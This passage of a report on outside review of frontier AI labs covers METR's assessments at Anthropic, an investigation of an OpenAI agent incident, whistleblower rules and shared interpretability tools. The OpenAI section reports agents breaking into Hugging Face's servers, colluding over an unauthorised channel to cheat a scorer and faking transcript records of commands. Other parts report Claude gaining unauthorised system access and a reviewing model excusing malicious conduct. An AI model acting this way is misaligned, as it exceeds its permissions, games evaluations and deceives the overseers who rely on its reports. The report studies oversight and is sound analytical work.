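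The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without the examples, outsiders can't tell whether the weakness was in white-box monitors, in models that read transcripts, or in both.

Anthropic gave METR far more access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

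More access for reviewers did not mean the public saw more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

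METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Part of the evidence is public, but readers have to take much of the rest on trust. In the public part, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

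The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI's effect on the pace of research less precisely than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a large speed-up that had not yet doubled the pace, while the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

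METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but says the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside review can also make a lab examine its own records more carefully. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts to share with METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

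### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had received tasks impossible to complete honestly.

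The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, OpenAI had added a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. All the transcripts included the agents' raw written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

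The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had not released. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. There may be good security reasons for this, but without access the investigators could not change a prompt to see whether the agents would still have attacked, or record the activations that a probe or an NLA needs. One of them, Greenblatt, knew this kind of tool, having helped propose an early design for NLAs.

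Without the model, the investigators had to rely heavily on what it had written, and some transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small examples of this. The investigators saw no sign of more serious tampering but could not rule it out.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the incident. It sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing and described plainly malicious behaviour too charitably. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

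The terms limited the investigation as well. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour had arisen in training, the question where interpretability might have helped most. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the raw reasoning to thirty, although the private report had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

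| Review | What the reviewers had | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, nine researchers | Most of the raw reasoning, and some details OpenAI considered commercially sensitive |
| Anthropic misalignment report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Examples that Anthropic withheld |
| Anthropic research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks inside, private data, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

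A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents.

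Wijk and colleagues were more positive about OpenAI, which they said had been forthcoming and had set a strong precedent. But they admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected some of their decisions while drafting. They stood by their conclusions. The weakness they disclosed is real, because investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism.

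Outsiders' findings can still have influence beyond the company. METR's president discussed the incident before a US Senate subcommittee five weeks after the report came out (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

### What employees can say

A lab's staff usually know more than any visiting reviewer, but they are less free to talk. Their contracts normally forbid sharing confidential information, which would include unpublished interpretability methods.

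SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU has extended its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. New York's act has no equivalent section.

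None of this gives researchers a right to publish. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to keep a useful method secret would usually have no protection, because secrecy alone is neither illegal nor a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR among the people an employee can tell.

That omission looks more important since OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, as The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

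OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR or the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

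The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to their joint letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

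In the letter, published on 8 October, they also denied leaking concerns to The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The Information had published an article on the subject. They feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't disclose without exposing confidential material or the private affairs of former staff. But "how he communicated with METR" could mean anything from sending a file without permission to being too frank, and outsiders would judge those very differently. OpenAI went ahead with its embedded assessments in November, so it has not ended all outside access.

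The dismissals may still make evaluation harder. METR's work at both companies depended on interviews with staff, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less. A lab could reduce this risk by writing down what its contacts may tell an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. Clear terms would also help the company if an employee did break them.

### Which of these norms are binding?

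| Practice | Status | If a lab stops |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 | The state can seek a penalty |
| Giving the AI Office documentation on how it tested a model | Law in the EU | The Commission can impose a fine |
| Following its published SB 53 framework | A promise that California enforces | The state can seek a penalty, unless the lab has changed the framework first |
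| Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap | Promise | Critics can object |
| Embedding outside evaluators | Promise, with terms set by agreement | The evaluator can leave and, if its terms allow, say why |
| Letting METR say whether redactions mattered | A term of particular agreements | METR can refuse the next engagement |
| Publishing interpretability papers and code | Custom | Outsiders may not notice |

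The law could come to cover more interpretability work without being amended. If a lab called a model safe mainly because a white-box monitor had found nothing wrong, a summary of its risk assessment that omitted the monitor would be hard to defend as accurate. Anthropic's team says its tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main evidence that a model is safe, so for now a lab can usually describe its assessment fairly without explaining how such tools work.

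## What could narrow the gap without full publication?

Labs could share tools, computing power, money or controlled access without publishing everything they know. Existing arrangements mostly help outsiders study open-weight models, which narrows the gap in scale. Outsiders would need access to the activations of closed models to learn much more about deployed models, but no frontier lab appears to offer this to researchers in general.

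| Arrangement | Who has tried it | Main cost | Gap it could narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools for open-weight models | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | The lab's computing and staff time | Scale |
| Remote access to open models' internals | A publicly funded US service | Hardware | Scale |
| Controlled access to closed models' internals | Labs, for a few chosen evaluators | Security and staff time | Knowledge of deployed models |
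| Publication on a fixed timetable | Software companies, for security flaws | A shorter lead over competitors | Ideas |
| Continuous review outside journals | Nobody yet, in the form proposed | Reviewers' time | Ideas, slightly |
| Grants for independent research | OpenAI, governments, foundations | Money | Ideas, and some of the gap in scale |

### Tools for open-weight models

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute and storage, so a lab can help by doing it once and releasing the SAEs. Google DeepMind did this for its open-weight Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024) and for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the second release required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters.

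The release covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team trained transcoders for every layer of all ten models, and SAEs at three places in each layer. These come with about 16,000 or 262,000 features and at two levels of sparsity. The team provided cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, only for the two smallest sizes.

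Researchers outside Google use these tools, though it is hard to tell how widely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAEs from the first release to argue that ordinary parts of a transformer are almost as easy to interpret. Its authors also wanted transcoders for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but knew of no public ones. DeepMind has since released transcoders for every size of Gemma 3. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on training better transcoders, cites the second release.

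These releases do a lab little commercial harm, because anyone can already download the models. They also reveal little about Gemini. But DeepMind's team had already deprioritized fundamental SAE research when it released the second set, so outsiders may get a large supply of a tool just as the lab that made it is shifting to other work. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) when those methods were newer, which probably helped outsiders more with ideas.

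### Running experiments on a shared computer

Even an open-weight model can be too large for a university group to run. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models for researchers. Northeastern University developed it with a computing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds the hardware. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes access as free for research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

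Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how an experiment works:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that names a model, a prompt and the internal values to read or change.
2. A free library called NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", which lists each value to read, what to calculate from it and where to put the result.
3. The library sends this graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
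4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's steps at the right points along the way.
5. The researcher gets back only the values that the code marked for saving.

In one example, the code sets three neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". A researcher can develop such code on a small model at home, then change one setting to run it on NDIF. Many people share each loaded model, so nobody has to pay for a private copy.

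Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also checked which models researchers studied in 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Much better open models were available, so secrecy can't explain all of this gap. But the figures are from 2024, and some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand.

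NDIF doesn't host Claude, GPT or Gemini because it needs a model's weights to run the model, and the labs keep theirs secret. A lab could use the existing software, NNsight, to run outsiders' experiments on its own servers without releasing the weights.

### Would controlled access to closed models be safe?

For years, researchers have proposed giving outside researchers more access to models, under the name "structured access". In 2022, GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying customers get. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers about what they needed and proposed a "research API", a programming interface with features such as fine-tuning and stable old model versions. They found that interpretability required the most access of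 any field they studied, and one interviewee said "you'd need everything". Even so, they left activations and weights out of their recommended interface because these were too sensitive and the methods that used them were still immature.

The main security worry is that someone could use activations to work out the weights. Many steps in a transformer multiply an activation x by a matrix of weights W:

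y = Wx

Suppose x has n numbers. An outsider who sees both x and y for n independent inputs can put the inputs side by side in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, then solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹

If n is 5,000, a few pages of text could be enough to recover one such matrix.

A lab could reduce this risk by returning less data from each experiment. If y also has 5,000 numbers, W contains 25 million weights. An outsider who received only one number per experiment, such as a probe's score, would need roughly 25 million answers to recover them, and the lab would have plenty of time to notice. This limit would suit someone testing a specific claim much better than someone training an SAE, which can take billions of activations. The SAE would have to be trained on the lab's servers, and the finished SAE would still reveal something about the model's design.

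Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, suggest other ways to protect the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do at plants. Confidentiality agreements would cover what they learned. Casper and colleagues add that a lab's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since labs regularly recruit from one another. The staff movements at Google DeepMind make this argument fairly convincing.

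Others still consider access to internals risky. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, rated read access to a model's internals as high-risk for both theft and accidental exposure. It rated permission to change the internals as riskier still, because an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. The ratings are only indicative, and Google supported the project. One of the paper's examples is Meta's LLaMA, which soon appeared on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in 2023. But a well-designed interface would not give researchers the weights.

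The demand on staff time is less dramatic but may matter just as much. Staff have to vet researchers, review their code and answer questions, often just before a launch. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that two outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recommend standard terms and a dedicated contact at each company to save time.

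European rules may not force much change. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels and think that even the lowest, which includes no access to model internals, could match one of the standards the code accepts. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that access to internals was highly limited and that developers decided who got it. Labs have since begun to embed evaluators, but these arrangements are for risk assessment. A researcher who wants to test whether Claude plans its rhymes needs to be able to publish the results, because unpublished research is of little use to others. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme for researchers, which could at least stop a lab from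 rejecting projects just because they might embarrass it.

A sensible first step would be to let outsiders repeat published experiments on older models. Checking the rhyme result would require access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a set of couplets and permission to change activations at a few layers. Researchers would need to see only the model's text output. This would let outsiders test a well-known claim on the model it describes while revealing little to competitors.

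### Could labs publish on a deadline?

Software security has a well-tested compromise between secrecy and publication. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing the details, commonly 90 days later. The vendor has time to fix the flaw, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the problem.

Coordinated disclosure works for some interpretability findings. If an outside tester discovers how to fool a white-box monitor and tells the lab, the lab can repair or replace the monitor before the tester publishes. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of disclosure and suggest that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

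Disclosure deadlines like those used for software flaws work less well for a lab's own methods. A patch removes most of the reason to keep a flaw secret, but there is no equivalent fix for a useful training insight. Its commercial value may fade as competitors catch up, while a finding that helps people build more dangerous models could remain harmful for years. There is also nobody to enforce the deadline. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it even if the vendor objects, but a lab that discovers a method is usually the only party that could describe it.

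A lab could promise to describe any method within 90 days of relying on it in a system card, or to explain why it won't. This would have changed almost nothing for NLAs, since Anthropic took 91 days to describe them. The promise would matter more for methods that a lab mentions once and never explains. But a lab could avoid the deadline by leaving the method out of the card, and outsiders would then know even less.

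Measuring the lag from a method's first use would avoid this, but outsiders don't know that date. A lab could write a dated internal description of the method and publish the document's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that reveals nothing useful about it. If the lab later released the document, anyone could check it against the code and confirm that it existed when the code was published. This would take almost no effort and would make lags easier to measure, though only for methods the lab chose to register and eventually release.

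No frontier lab appears to have adopted this kind of timetable for interpretability. The six-month wait reported at Google DeepMind comes with no promise of publication.

### Review that continues after publication

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that reviewers keep working on a paper after it comes out. The proposal appeared at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, and begins with two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. A third paper showed in 2025 that both explanations were partly correct, but that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

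Small choices of method can easily cause such disagreements. In activation patching, researchers copy one component's activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run on an altered prompt. They score component k by how much this improves some measure F of performance:

score of k = F(altered run with k patched) − F(altered run)

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of F can change which components look important. Suppose a model is choosing between three words, each with a starting score (logit) of 0. Patching component A raises the right word to 2 but raises an unrelated third word to 3. Patching component B raises only the right word, to 1. If F is the right word's lead over the second word, A looks twice as important as B. If F is the probability of the right word, patching A lowers it from 33% to 26%, while patching B raises it to 58%. Two papers that chose F differently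 could therefore reach different conclusions about A without either containing a mistake.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. Others could comment or continue the work at any time. The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. Good practices would gradually become written guidelines, which users could challenge and revise.

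The platform has no users yet, and finding reviewers may be its biggest problem. Distill's volunteer editors burned out even though they handled fairly few articles. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles will reward people for reviewing, much as programmers build a reputation by contributing to open-source software. AI could also do some of the reviewing. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes agents that review interpretability research by examining its code and data as well as the paper.

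Better review could help ideas spread by saving researchers from dead ends others have already tried. It would be less useful for work on closed models, because reviewers couldn't rerun the experiments.

### Paying for independent research

OpenAI has given $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK AI Security Institute. That is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and sometimes computing resources. The fund covers alignment research in general, including economics and cryptography, so interpretability will get only part of the money. OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence which projects the fund chooses.

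Grants of this size can substantially help work on open models, and even a small grant could pay for a serious attempt. At an assumed £3 per GPU-hour, the 576 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA would cost less than £2,000, though failed runs and salaries would cost much more.

Funded outsiders can also produce ideas that labs find useful. Nora Belrose, a co-author of *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), came up with "skip transcoders", which add a simple direct path from a transcoder's input to its output. A grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and a cloud company supplied the computing. Eleven months later, Google DeepMind included transcoders with skip connections in its second Gemma Scope release and recommended them over ordinary transcoders.

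OpenAI's grant does not include access to the internals of its models. The company acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models, and presents the grant as support for other kinds of research. It could also let a few funded projects run experiments on one of its older closed models, and would probably spend more on staff time than on computing to do so.
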